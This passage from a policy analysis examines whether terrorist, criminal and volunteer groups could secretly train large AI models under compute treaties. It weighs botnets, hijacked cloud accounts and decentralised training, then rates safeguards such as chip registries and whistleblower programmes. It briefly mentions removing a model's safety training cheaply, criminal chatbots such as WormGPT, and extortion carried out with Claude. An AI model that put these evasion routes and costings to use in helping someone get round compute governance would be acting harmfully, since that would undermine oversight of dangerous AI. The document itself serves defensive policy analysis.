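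Danzig explains the difference by arguing that germ weapons depend on practical skill, whereas a trained chemist can "follow the recipe", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) put more weight on the cult itself, arguing that fantasy, ideology and capricious leadership held back its nuclear and chemical projects. The evidence from the mice supports their view, since the cult sprayed its poison despite good evidence that it was useless.

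Training a model of moderate size is more like making sarin than growing anthrax. Researchers publish detailed methods and working code, and one H100 behaves much like another. A developer can test a method cheaply on a small model, then see from the first day of the full run whether the loss is falling. The work also carries no risk of poisoning. A group that had a few competent engineers and listened to them would therefore have a better chance of success than Aum Shinrikyo had with biological weapons.

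But choosing data and rescuing a large run that goes wrong also take skill, and a group with no experience might waste its budget on several failures. Even if it succeeded, it would still have to use the model to cause harm. Written advice from a model might not have given Aum's biologists the practical skill they lacked, although a model that could diagnose their mistakes might have helped more.

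Bleek warns against drawing too much comfort from the failures of one bizarre cult. He blames Aum's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and thinks later groups may be less inept. The cult also kept trying for about five years, and the police did not stop it. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. A group training a model on a room full of computers would be less likely to prompt such complaints.

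Most violent groups never attempt anything so complicated. In *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors*, Lucey (2021) reviews research finding that terrorists prefer familiar methods and innovate only when they have to. More complex weapons cost more, need more experts and are less likely to succeed. Groups that managed difficult engineering usually had somewhere safe to experiment, as Colombia's FARC guerrillas did when they built submarines in the jungle. Lucey compares Aum with the Islamic State and concludes that a group is more likely to pursue chemical weapons if it has a safe haven or can change its technical approach.

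### Chips, skills and secrecy

A group that wanted to perform 10^24 FLOP in a year would need about 80 H100s, which fit in ten servers and draw about as much power as a small supermarket's refrigerators and lights. Buying them would cost about $2.5 million at MIRI's 2025 prices. Eighty chips is far below the roughly 760 at which the American remote-access rule begins to apply, and is a small order for a large cloud company. A group that could get ten servers would have no technical reason to spread them across several sites.

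MIRI's treaty would change that, because it would make a cluster of ten servers in one room illegal. A group could then split the run between two 16-chip sites, as in Rahman's cheapest example, and wait about two years. Distributed training would therefore help a poor group most under the strictest rules, but those rules would also make it harder to buy even 32 chips without leaving a record.

Paying for chips may be harder than raising the money. JNIM taxes gold mines, charges road tolls and steals livestock, and its kidnappers mostly collect cash. Jihadist groups still depend heavily on local extortion and taxation but increasingly use cryptocurrency, according to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*. However, Islamic State Khorasan lost control of about $100,000 in cryptocurrency when police arrested several people and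 nobody else could open their digital wallets, according to the UN Security Council. The Council also found that groups under UN sanctions use internet services that they probably have to pay for, so sanctions do not make such purchases impossible.

Small cells have almost no chance of paying for a training run. A network of Bangladeshi workers in Malaysia that raised funds for the Islamic State had 100 to 150 members, who each paid about $120 a year. Its whole annual income would have bought roughly 10^22 FLOP.

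Skilled people are probably scarcer than chips. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State have publicly appealed for computer experts, and an established hacking group, the Cyber Jihad Movement, pledged allegiance to al-Qaeda's de facto leader in August 2025. Hackers could help steal chips or credentials, but they don't necessarily know how to train a large model. Holding territory can also drive experts away. Fortune reported that many oil engineers and other professionals fled the areas the Islamic State controlled. Machine-learning engineers could leave even more easily, because so many companies want to hire them.

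Criminal groups can offer engineers high pay, and some use force. The Zetas cartel built a radio network across much of Mexico, reportedly with the help of kidnapped engineers. But an unwilling engineer could badly damage a training run, and the kidnappers might not know enough to notice.

Of the groups in the table, ransomware groups look best placed to train a model this way. They already employ programmers, hold their money in cryptocurrency and rent servers under false names. Leaked messages from one group, Conti, described salaried staff, managers and recruiters, much like those of an ordinary software company.

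That leak also shows how badly such groups keep secrets. Somebody published Conti's internal chats in 2022 after its leaders declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. British police and their partners secretly gained access to LockBit's systems before taking over its website in 2024. The engineer who built Guzmán's encrypted phone network began cooperating with the FBI, which then recorded the cartel's calls.

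The one-in-1,000 annual leak rate used earlier is far too low for an armed group, which faces many more informers, raids and defections. If each person instead had a 5% chance of exposing the project in a year, ten people would have a 60% chance of keeping it secret for that long, and 50 people would have only an 8% chance. Key people could also be killed during the year. In August 2025, for example, a drone strike killed a man who oversaw much of the Islamic State's funding in Iraq.

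Exposure does not always end a project. Conti kept attacking victims for weeks after the leak, and members who stayed in Russia had little reason to fear extradition. A group with a friendly government can survive without secrecy, but that government might stop the project if it saw the model as a threat.

### Hijacked computers

A criminal group might try to avoid buying or renting chips by using a botnet, which is a network of computers or other devices that someone controls without the owners' permission. Some botnets contain millions of devices, so they might look like a free supply of compute for decentralised training.

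| Botnet | Reported size | Main documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai (2016) | About 600,000 devices, mostly cameras and routers | Flooding websites with traffic |
| Smominru (2018) | Over 526,000 Windows computers | Mining cryptocurrency |
| Emotet (dismantled 2021) | Over 1.6 million computers | Installing other criminals' malware |
| 911 S5 (dismantled 2024) | 19 million internet addresses | Selling access to the owners' connections |
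| BadBox 2.0 (2025) | Over 10 million Android devices | Advertising fraud and selling connections |

None of these documented uses is model training, but that is only weak evidence that botnets aren't used for it, since an operator who trained a model might not be caught or might keep quiet about it. The hardware is a better reason to doubt that botnets are used for training.

Cameras, routers and television boxes are useless for training a large model, and most home computers are not much better. Even among users of the gaming service Steam, who have unusually powerful machines, only a few per cent have a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameter, its gradient and the optimiser's records, so a 24-gigabyte card can train a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters needs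 about 1.1 terabytes, the full memory of 47 such cards.

Suppose a botnet has a million computers, 1% of them have a suitable card, and each card is free a quarter of the time. About 2,500 cards would then be working at any moment. If each is a sixth as fast as an H100, they would perform about 5×10^24 FLOP in a year. Epoch AI's rule for the losses from splitting the work would reduce this to a little over 10^24 useful FLOP, which in theory is enough to exceed MIRI's limit.

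Almost all of that would be wasted if every card trained its own copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The copies would have to process about 4,000 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model that small. To train a larger model, dozens of machines would have to share each copy. If every machine had a 99% chance of staying online for the next hour, a set of 47 would have only a 62% chance of all staying online. Owners turn off their computers, start games and install security updates, and many would notice a graphics card running at full power all night.

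A botnet's owner also has easier ways to make money. Security researchers estimated that Smominru's operators had mined cryptocurrency worth about $3 million. Prosecutors say the man behind 911 S5 made about $99 million in four years by selling access to his victims' connections. Renting as much useful computing as the imaginary botnet above provides would cost about $1.6 million. An owner who wanted a model would therefore do better to sell access to the botnet and rent proper chips with the proceeds.

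### Hijacked cloud accounts

Stolen or fraudulent cloud accounts are a more realistic source of compute, because the machines are reliable and some have advanced AI chips. In 2021 an American, Charles Parks, used companies he had set up to obtain $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud providers without paying. He used it to mine less than $1 million worth of cryptocurrency, and later went to prison. At $2 per chip-hour, $3.5 million would rent enough H100 time for about 2.5×10^24 FLOP.

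In January 2024, Ukrainian police arrested a man who had allegedly used hijacked accounts to create more than a million virtual servers and mine cryptocurrency, making about $2 million.

These cases make it plausible that a criminal could steal enough computing to pass 10^24 FLOP, but they do not show that anyone could get that much time on advanced AI chips, which cloud companies ration and monitor more closely than ordinary servers. The owner of a hijacked account would also see the bill within about a month. A thief could spread a training run over many accounts and use low-communication methods to continue as providers closed some of them, but would need a steady supply of new accounts.

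Since 2024, thieves have also used stolen cloud credentials to run finished models at the victim's expense. The security company Sysdig calculated that one such attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. Microsoft sued a group that had allegedly stolen customers' access to its AI services and resold it to people who wanted to make forbidden images. These thieves gained access to much better models than they could have trained themselves.

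### Cheaper ways to get a dangerous model

A group that wants harmful help from AI can try to misuse a commercial model, download an open-weight model, or adapt an open-weight model to its purpose. All three cost much less than training a new one.

| Route | Approximate cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse a commercial model | $20 to $200 a month for a subscription | The company may refuse requests, close the account or alert the police |
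| Run an open-weight model | A few thousand dollars for a suitable computer | The model may be a year behind the best |
| Adapt an open-weight model | From a few hundred dollars up to about $140,000 for 10^23 FLOP | The group needs suitable data and some skill |
| Train a new model with 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million or more | The group needs chips, experts and months of secrecy |

Training a model is the most expensive way for a terrorist group to get one, and the result would probably be worse than a model it could download. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released for anyone to download in December 2024, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. A terrorist group's first attempt, with a third of the compute and less expertise, would be unlikely to match it, let alone later open-weight models.

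Adapting an existing model is cheap because someone else has already paid for most of the training. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's 70-billion-parameter models for less than $200. Kembery cites GPT4chan, a model trained on racist posts, which people downloaded nearly 1,500 times before its hosting site removed it.

Criminals have mostly taken these cheaper routes. WormGPT, a chatbot that went on sale to criminals in 2023, was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots sold under the same name. The sellers advertised the AI as their own, but they had only changed how existing models behaved. Cato found that one chatbot ran on xAI's commercial model Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

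Others use a commercial model directly. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, with some demands above $500,000. Such reports, like the later one about the Russian espionage group, would rarely reveal a group that trained its own model.

The UN's monitoring team does not have that blind spot, since it gets much of its information from governments. Its February 2026 report found that terrorist groups were becoming more proficient with AI but used it "primarily in propaganda", and that this was not a step change in what they could do. At an August meeting, a senior UN official told the Security Council that terrorist groups were exploiting advances in AI (United Nations, 2026). Another official had earlier described the Islamic State's use of AI for recruitment, fundraising and propaganda, according to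 the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw. One analyst told Rudaw that there was not too much cause for concern at the moment, but that the group had a record of adapting quickly.

This evidence suggests that most groups with harmful aims currently have no reason to train a large model. Cartels and ransomware groups want profits, and existing models can write fraudulent messages or malicious code. Insurgents want recruits and territory. The most likely exception would be another wealthy apocalyptic movement with technically trained members, who might not care whether the returns justified the cost.

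The cheaper alternatives to training a model could become less attractive if companies got much better at stopping misuse, or if open-weight developers stopped releasing models with dangerous capabilities. A strict treaty could bring about both changes. But people would still have the models they had already downloaded, so a group would have a reason to train its own only if it wanted an ability that those models lacked and could not gain through further adaptation.

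## Volunteer collectives and hobbyists

Volunteers could lend the kind of scattered hardware that a botnet's owner has to steal. Organisers and researchers disagree about whether many small contributions could add up to a significant training run. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz hopes that pooled machines will one day train the world's largest models, and his company, Macrocosmos, builds software for that purpose. Jaime Sevilla, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of the field, thinks the method can work at that scale but doubts that the projects will find enough chips this decade.

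### The runs so far

The table lists the main runs. Figures that begin with "about" come from the standard formula of six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training FLOP | Who supplied the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 6×10^22 | Approved contributors, with up to 112 H100s at once |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | About 2.9×10^23 | Approved contributors |
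| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 4.8×10^23 | At least 70 participants, with no approval needed |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | About 7×10^20 | One company, which rented 48 older chips |
| Teutonic-I | August 2026 | 8.6 billion | Unknown | Competing participants |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | About 5×10^21 | Home computers, cloud customers and small operators |

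Covenant-72B still seems to be the largest published run on pooled hardware, nine months after its release. Orion-100B has more parameters, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after two days to save money. By then it had used less than 1/700 of Covenant-72B's compute.

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency for computing work. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the project's new operators had promised a model 14 times larger by the end of May. Instead, they produced Teutonic-I, which is about an eighth of Covenant-72B's size. They have also prepared a 110-billion-parameter model, but its parameters were still random numbers, according to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of the model's description.

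An open project can grow faster if it finds a rich donor. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token, and its training on 18 trillion tokens was due to finish on 1 December. The run would take about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total and more than MIRI's treaty would allow. Anyone can follow the training live, but it doesn't depend on thousands of people lending their machines.

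### How good the models are

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares its model with earlier pooled runs and with models trained in ordinary data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Model | Where it trained | Training FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6×10^22 | 32.7% | 70.3% |
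| LLaMA-2-7B | Data centre | About 8×10^22 | 41.7% | 76.2% |
| Consilience | Over the internet | About 2.9×10^23 | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8×10^23 | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| K2 | Data centre | About 5.5×10^23 | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | About 8.4×10^23 | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Its developer, Nous Research, presents it in *The Next Phase of Psyche* mainly as proof that such a run was possible. Covenant-72B was the first pooled model to match data-centre models trained with similar or more compute. The comparison somewhat favours Covenant-72B, because one of those models, Meta's LLaMA-2, was released in 2023, and developers have since learned to choose better training text. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) calls Covenant-72B impressive but a long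 way from the most advanced models, which train on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

Teutonic-I reached a higher MMLU score, 75.3%, by a different method. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, each participant took the best existing version, trained it alone on any data and hardware, and submitted the result. A submission replaced the current version only if it was measurably better at predicting text. Over 70 days, 203 of 2,163 submissions succeeded. Participants never had to synchronise their machines, but most of their work did not go into the final model. The developers have not named the datasets or shown that the test questions were absent from them, so the score may be inflated.

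Reinforcement learning suits small contributors better, because they can generate practice answers without holding everything needed for training. More than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2 this way. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, but they could not tell whether pooling machines was the cause. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project, in a centralised setting.

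### Who can afford to take part

Few hobbyists could have joined the Covenant-72B run. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent. The run would have taken about 80 days, judging by the batch size, the length of each round and the average of 16.9 contributors. Renting the hardware for that long would have cost a participant about $96,000. Most participants presumably joined for Bittensor's payments and were closer to small contractors than to volunteers.

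Cruz's alternative is to split each model across many machines, so that a participant needs only one chip. Orion-100B was trained on chips that cost $1.25 an hour, at about 65% of the speed the same chips would have reached in one data centre. But Macrocosmos rented all of them itself, from data centres in the United States. It has not yet shown that the system works at that size with unreliable home computers.

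Pluralis, another company that builds software for pooled training, has come closer to training with real hobbyists. It trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world. In a later 8-billion-parameter run, Pluralis was supplying 92% of the computing power itself, according to its live dashboard. The contributors' 8% had a combined rated speed of only about two H100s. For its rated computing power, the system processed 37% less text than eight H100s in one machine would.

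### How large a pool could become

The compute used in decentralised runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and late 2025, from which Epoch AI derives a growth rate of about 20-fold a year. Slow connections would not stop that growth soon. Sevilla calculates that better compression would have let INTELLECT-1's network train with 64 times more compute, and that exchanging updates during training might allow another fourfold increase. Together, these gains would allow a run of about 1.5×10^25 FLOP.

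Finding the chips is the harder problem. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest active network, which was training Covenant-72B, ran at 9×10^17 useful FLOP per second. A leading data centre could perform about 3×10^20, over 300 times as much. But the details that Lidin and colleagues later published imply that the run averaged only about 7×10^16, equivalent to about 170 H100s. That would make the network more than 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

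Sevilla uses two earlier projects to judge how much hardware people might pool:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, reached 2.43×10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. A training run at that speed for 100 days would use about 2×10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold.
- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money would pay for an AI site drawing a gigawatt, which could train a model with about 3×10^27 FLOP.

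The scale of Folding@home and Bitcoin does not show that an AI project could attract as much hardware. Folding@home reached its peak in 2020, when hundreds of thousands of people wanted to help with COVID-19 research. It also gave each computer a separate piece of work, and Kryś and colleagues warn that its raw speed does not translate directly into AI training. Bitcoin's specialised chips cannot train models, so Bitcoin is comparable only in how much money people invest in hardware. Bitcoin miners expect to earn their investment back, whereas a project that gives its model away has no obvious way to repay contributors. Start-ups working on decentralised AI had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, enough to rent chips for one non-distributed training run of 10^26 FLOP with almost nothing left for staff.

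Based on these comparisons, Sevilla thinks future runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than those of 2025, which would leave room for three to six more years of rapid growth. At 20-fold growth a year, however, a 50-fold increase would take only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8 years. This strengthens his reasons for doubting that pooled runs will catch up this decade, because he calculates that they would need five and a half years of such growth.

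The 2026 runs have fallen well behind the earlier trend. A 20-fold increase on Consilience would have produced a run of about 6×10^24 FLOP by now, 12 times Covenant-72B's total. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did 16 months earlier, which is growth of about 5-fold a year. If nobody has finished a larger run since, growth over the two years since INTELLECT-1 falls to less than 3-fold a year. One big project could restore the trend, since there have been so few runs.

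Pooled projects might still come closer to leading models in ability than in compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is at most about 200 times what Covenant-72B used. Sevilla measured a thousandfold gap between Covenant-72B and xAI's Grok 4. At 5-fold growth a year, a collective would need a little over three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and it would also need training methods as good as Anthropic's to match those Claude models. Collectives matter sooner for a rule as strict as MIRI's, since Covenant-72B used almost half of the compute that the treaty would allow.

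### Who answers for the model

No pooled run has come near the thresholds for the strictest duties, which are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California. Some lighter EU duties apply to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a text-generating model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and both Consilience and Covenant-72B exceed that. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from several requirements unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

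Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, even for free. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider in a consortium is usually the coordinator. Covenant AI, which organised and released Covenant-72B, is therefore probably that model's provider. California's SB 53 applies to a person who "trained, or initiated the training of" a large enough model, which also points to the organiser. But whether a model is large enough depends on the compute that this person has used or intends to use, and an organiser might argue that the contributors used most of it.

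Neither law imposes duties on someone merely for lending chips. Contributors could be liable under more general rules if they knowingly helped with a crime or shared control of the project. In 2023 an American court fined Ooki DAO, a trading platform governed by its token holders, about $640,000 and ordered it to shut down its website. That year, another court let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that a similar project's token holders were business partners, each potentially responsible for its debts. A person who votes on how to run a training project would face more legal risk than one who only rents it a machine.

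If a group with no organiser, company or votes published a model, regulators might have nobody to treat as the provider until a business offered the model under its own name. But so far, every project in the table of runs has had an identifiable organiser.

Most collectives recruit in public, show their progress on dashboards and release their models, partly because many of them want to keep a few companies from controlling AI. Kryś and colleagues describe such motives as mainly ideological. Even a model developed openly is outside the law's reach if it falls below a legal threshold or has no clear provider.

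Contributors can be much harder to identify than the run itself. Lidin and colleagues could count participants only by their registration numbers on the blockchain, so a regulator could watch the run without learning who owned the machines. That anonymity would itself violate MIRI's treaty, because a participant's eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, just above the limit for unregistered hardware.

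### Whether anyone could order a halt

A court could have stopped the Covenant-72B run, at least for a time, by targeting one of several things it depended on. A validator program scored participants' updates and chose which ones to use in each round. Participants exchanged these updates through storage accounts with Cloudflare, an American company. They also expected payment. A court order to Covenant AI or Cloudflare would probably have interrupted training within hours.

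A dispute in April 2026 suggests that one person may also have had such power. Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused a co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping authority over the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre exits network as TAO falls 15* reports that the company alleged he had suspended payments to its projects. If he did, a government could have tried to make him suspend payments to a project too.

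But an interruption might not last. Less than two weeks later, BlockEden.xyz reported that participants had restarted Covenant AI's three projects from public code without the company. A determined group could likewise replace the validator, move its files to another storage company, and use saved copies of the unfinished model to continue from where the run stopped.

Kryś and colleagues worry most about a network in which the machines coordinate directly. If some machines left, the others would reorganise and accept replacements, so a government would have to find enough participants to make training impractical. Tornado Cash, a service that disguises cryptocurrency payments, is a partial precedent. The United States sanctioned it in 2022 and later charged two of its developers, but the core software kept running on the Ethereum blockchain. A training run is easier to disrupt because it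 needs thousands of expensive chips for months, and many owners would leave if payments stopped or prosecution seemed likely.

A government could also disrupt an open run by joining it. When Macrocosmos launched its first public run in June 2025, overload and hostile participants brought it down almost immediately. Covenant-72B's validator was designed to reject harmful or copied updates, so its run would be harder to sabotage.

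### Contributors who don't know what they are training

A malicious organiser could advertise a harmless project and use the contributors' machines to train a dangerous model. Contributors might be quick to recruit. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model*, an enthusiast's account, describes how small payments drew 128 strangers' machines into one training run within minutes. The organiser would avoid a cloud company's customer checks and, unlike a botnet operator, would not need to break into anyone's computer.

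How much contributors could discover depends on how the project divides the work. In a run like Covenant-72B, each participant has a full copy of the model and can test it, share it or look at the training data, so the organiser would struggle to keep the model secret or exclusive. In a system like Pluralis's, each machine holds only one part of the model, so a contributor cannot test the whole. An organiser who collected all the parts might have the only complete copy.

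Even then, the organiser would need a lot of cooperation. At the average speed of the Covenant-72B run, a model would take nearly six months to reach 10^24 FLOP, and contributors would expect to see results. The organiser would also have to pay them or offer a convincing cause. Someone who could afford to pay them could rent the same computing power for less, unless the customer checks were a serious obstacle.

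The deception would be easier if the organiser needed only to adapt an existing model. A run of 10^23 FLOP would take about 17 days at the same speed, and the contributors might think they were improving an ordinary chatbot. Deceived contributors would usually lack the intent needed for a serious crime. Contributors could guard against deception by insisting on public data and independent tests during training, but those who joined only for the money might not bother.

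## Which safeguards work against which actors

Governments have stronger tools than volunteers for uncovering secret training runs, but a measure that exposes a company or a criminal group may not expose a state. In April, MIRI argued that tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites would together make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a large distributed run secret. MIRI did not distinguish states from weaker evaders, but Rahman, who works there, did so a month later.

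| Measure | Effect on non-state evaders | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold (1,280 gigabytes) | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

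He recommends only the first four. Speed caps would have to make home connections far slower than they are now, and monitoring reveals little because most traffic is encrypted.

These ratings are Rahman's judgements. He explains his reasoning but uses no scoring method or data on past detections, and the memory threshold is his own proposal. His "non-state" column covers actors ranging from Google to individual hobbyists.

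### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry records who owns which AI chips and where they are, and owners must report every sale, move and disposal. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to list every cluster above the registration limit. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any chips moved. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

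Rahman thinks a registry works especially well against distributed training because splitting a run across sites requires more chips. By Epoch AI's rule, a 10^26 FLOP run that needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days at one site would need about 88,000 for the same period across 300 sites. An actor with 50,000 untracked chips could finish the run within 100 days at one site, but would need nearly six months across 300 sites.

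A registry should work best against large firms, which buy chips in bulk and keep accounts that an auditor can compare with the list. It would reveal less about a volunteer collective. Under the draft treaty, countries need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips outside registered clusters, so many members with a few chips each might not appear. A registry is harder to rely on against a state, because the suspect government compiles the list. Scher and colleagues concede that a country could undermine its own count, so other governments would need to check the entries against factory output. Rahman's "medium" rating seems fair for a state that imports its chips but generous for one that makes them.

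Location checks would add evidence that does not depend on the owner's word. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. The signal has to travel both ways and can't go faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply in 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow the area. This can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is now somewhere else, but it can't identify the building. Rahman adds that if many chips stopped answering at once, this would alert the authorities.

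The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether such checks are practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in America's proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But in December 2025 it announced software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and may show which country the chips are in.

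Both accounts could be true, but for different standards of security. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that basic on-chip controls could be ready within months, but that controls able to withstand a competent state that feared being caught would take two to five years. The basic version might be enough against resellers and small smugglers. Chips already in use lack the stronger version, so Rahman's "medium" rating against states applies to a future registry.

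### Whistleblowers

Every site in a split run adds buyers, installers and technicians who might report it. If each site has the same number of staff, using five times as many sites cuts an 80% chance of staying secret to 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). Rahman rates whistleblower programmes highly against non-state evaders for this reason, and because the programmes need no new hardware.

He would extend a U.S. Senate bill, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which would pay people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of any fine the government collects as a result. Non-citizens could claim, and anyone could report anonymously, although the government might require a name before paying. An employee whose employer retaliated could sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The Senate passed the bill on 20 May, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate passes Rounds' bill to crack down on smuggling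 of U.S. chips*. A House committee had approved a companion version in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Under the bill, a whistleblower's share of such a fine would be $30 million to $90 million. But the bill covers only breaches of export controls, so an engineer who reported an illegal training run on legally bought chips would get nothing.

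Whistleblower programmes would probably work better against firms than against other non-state actors. A firm's employee can expect a court to enforce the protections, whereas a cartel member who informs risks being killed. An insider in a volunteer collective that trains in public could reveal little beyond who is really paying for the run or what it is for.

Rahman's rating against states is "low" because insiders abroad are hard to reach. He cites no historical cases, but insiders have exposed at least two secret state weapons programmes.

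The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s that employed roughly 30,000 people at its height. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. But they learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

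Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, secretly photographed an underground plant there that made plutonium for weapons. The *Sunday Times* published his account in 1986. The United States had known about the reactor at Dimona since 1960, but American scientists had not found the plant when they toured the site several times on visits arranged in advance. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu shortly before publication, and he spent 18 years in prison.

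The two cases suggest very different rates of exposure. If Biopreparat had an average of 15,000 employees over 15 years, Pasechnik was one informant in 225,000 person-years of work. About 150 people reportedly had access to the Dimona plant, so over 20 years Vanunu was one in 3,000 person-years. For the earlier example of a run on 305 sites with 1,525 staff, Dimona's rate gives a 40% chance of exposure within a year, and Biopreparat's gives less than 1%. These are crude figures from single cases. Many Biopreparat employees did not know what their work was for, so the number of people who understand a project may matter more than the number who work on it.

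Insiders can therefore expose a state, but probably too slowly to stop a particular training run. Both programmes ran for at least 15 years before the decisive disclosure, but a covert training run might finish in one or two. Rahman's rating of "low" seems right for a single run but too pessimistic for a treaty meant to last decades.

Neither Pasechnik nor Vanunu responded to a reward programme. Pasechnik needed a country that would take him in, and Vanunu needed a newspaper to publish his story. Scher and colleagues' proposal reflects this better than the American bill does, because it would offer informants asylum as well as money and would also protect their families and close associates. A share of the fine is a weak incentive to report a foreign government, which is unlikely to pay one. But it could persuade a warehouse worker or broker to report the companies that supply a state's project.

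### The memory threshold

MIRI's original definition of a cluster counted only computing speed, so a site could stay below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents while having far more memory than 16 H100s. More memory lets a site train a larger model, which avoids some of the waste from overtraining a small one. Rahman found that this made evasion considerably cheaper, and MIRI changed the definition. A cluster must now be registered if it exceeds either the computing speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes.

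Rahman calculates that the change cuts the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The evader would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model. He estimates the extra cost at 50%, which would raise the price of a 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to about $46 million. The limit does not affect his estimates for 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP, because those already assume sites with the memory of 16 H100s.

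Giving states and weaker actors the same rating is hard to justify. An extra $15 million could end a private group's project but would hardly affect a state's budget. The extra sites are a bigger problem for a state than the cost, because each one adds staff and purchases that another government might notice. The memory limit therefore helps against states mainly by making other measures more effective.

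Rahman expects little inconvenience for ordinary users because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. But a server with eight of AMD's MI300X chips has 1,536 gigabytes and is only about as fast as 11 H100s. Anyone who owned even one of these servers would have to register it, so the requirement would burden some laboratories and small companies more than he suggests.

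### Challenge inspections

In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. They could compare the chips' serial numbers with the registry, see whether the chips were running, interview staff, and look for saved models or records of data exchanged with other sites. Rahman thinks a visit to even one node could expose the whole operation. Some new training methods can continue after losing nodes, so he recommends that inspectors coordinate visits across a suspected network.

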